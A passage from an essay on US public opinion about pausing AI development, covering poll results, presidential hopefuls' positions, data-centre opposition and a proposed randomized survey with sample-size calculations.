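In 2023 fewer than 1 per cent of Americans named AI as the most important political issue, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023). AI has become more prominent since then, and 74 per cent of the AI Policy Institute's sample in June 2026 expected its political importance to grow. But people who expect others to care more about AI may not vote on the issue themselves.

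Suppose one voter in a hundred on each side of the Data for Progress question chose a candidate on that issue alone. A candidate who backed the bill would gain about 0.4 points (1 per cent of the 43-point gap between 68 and 25). That could decide a close race, but most politicians would worry more about prices or health care.

Likely candidates for president seem to have made a similar calculation. In August 2026, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that Democrats who might run in 2028 had avoided endorsing a halt to AI development. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill on data centres and declined to comment on halting AI development. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on building data centres in three states.

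Data centres are easier to campaign on because voters can see them and pay the electricity bills, but opposition to them still depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute found 57 per cent support for banning local data centres when the alternative had no AI rules, and 38 per cent when it had safeguards. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers ranked about as high as keeping AI under human control. A politician could address much of this concern without a treaty.

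Neither Republicans nor Democrats have much of an advantage on AI, according to AP-NORC, although 67 per cent of adults disapprove of how Trump has handled it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with degrees, senior jobs and high incomes preferred safety over innovation less strongly than others did, so the people with the most influence may be less worried.

### A survey that would settle the question

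A pollster could answer the main question fairly cheaply. Each person would read one of three proposals, chosen at random, with the same limit on training and the same duration:

1. The United States pauses, whatever China does.
2. The United States pauses only once China has agreed to the same pause.
3. The second proposal, with inspectors in both countries and a right to resume if either cheats.

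Comparing the first two groups would show how much China's participation matters, and comparing the last two would show how much inspections and an exit clause add. Everyone should read the same short arguments for and against a pause, including its likely economic cost. After answering, respondents could read the other versions, so that the pollster could count how many would accept a shared pause but reject a lone one.

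With 1,000 people in each group and support near 60 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 4.3 points. With about 1,500 per group, the pollster would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of five points. Having the same chance among Republicans alone, who make up about a third of voters, would require about 4,500 per group. The pollster should also ask people whether they would vote against a candidate who disagreed with them, and whether they would still support the second proposal if China had not joined after two years.
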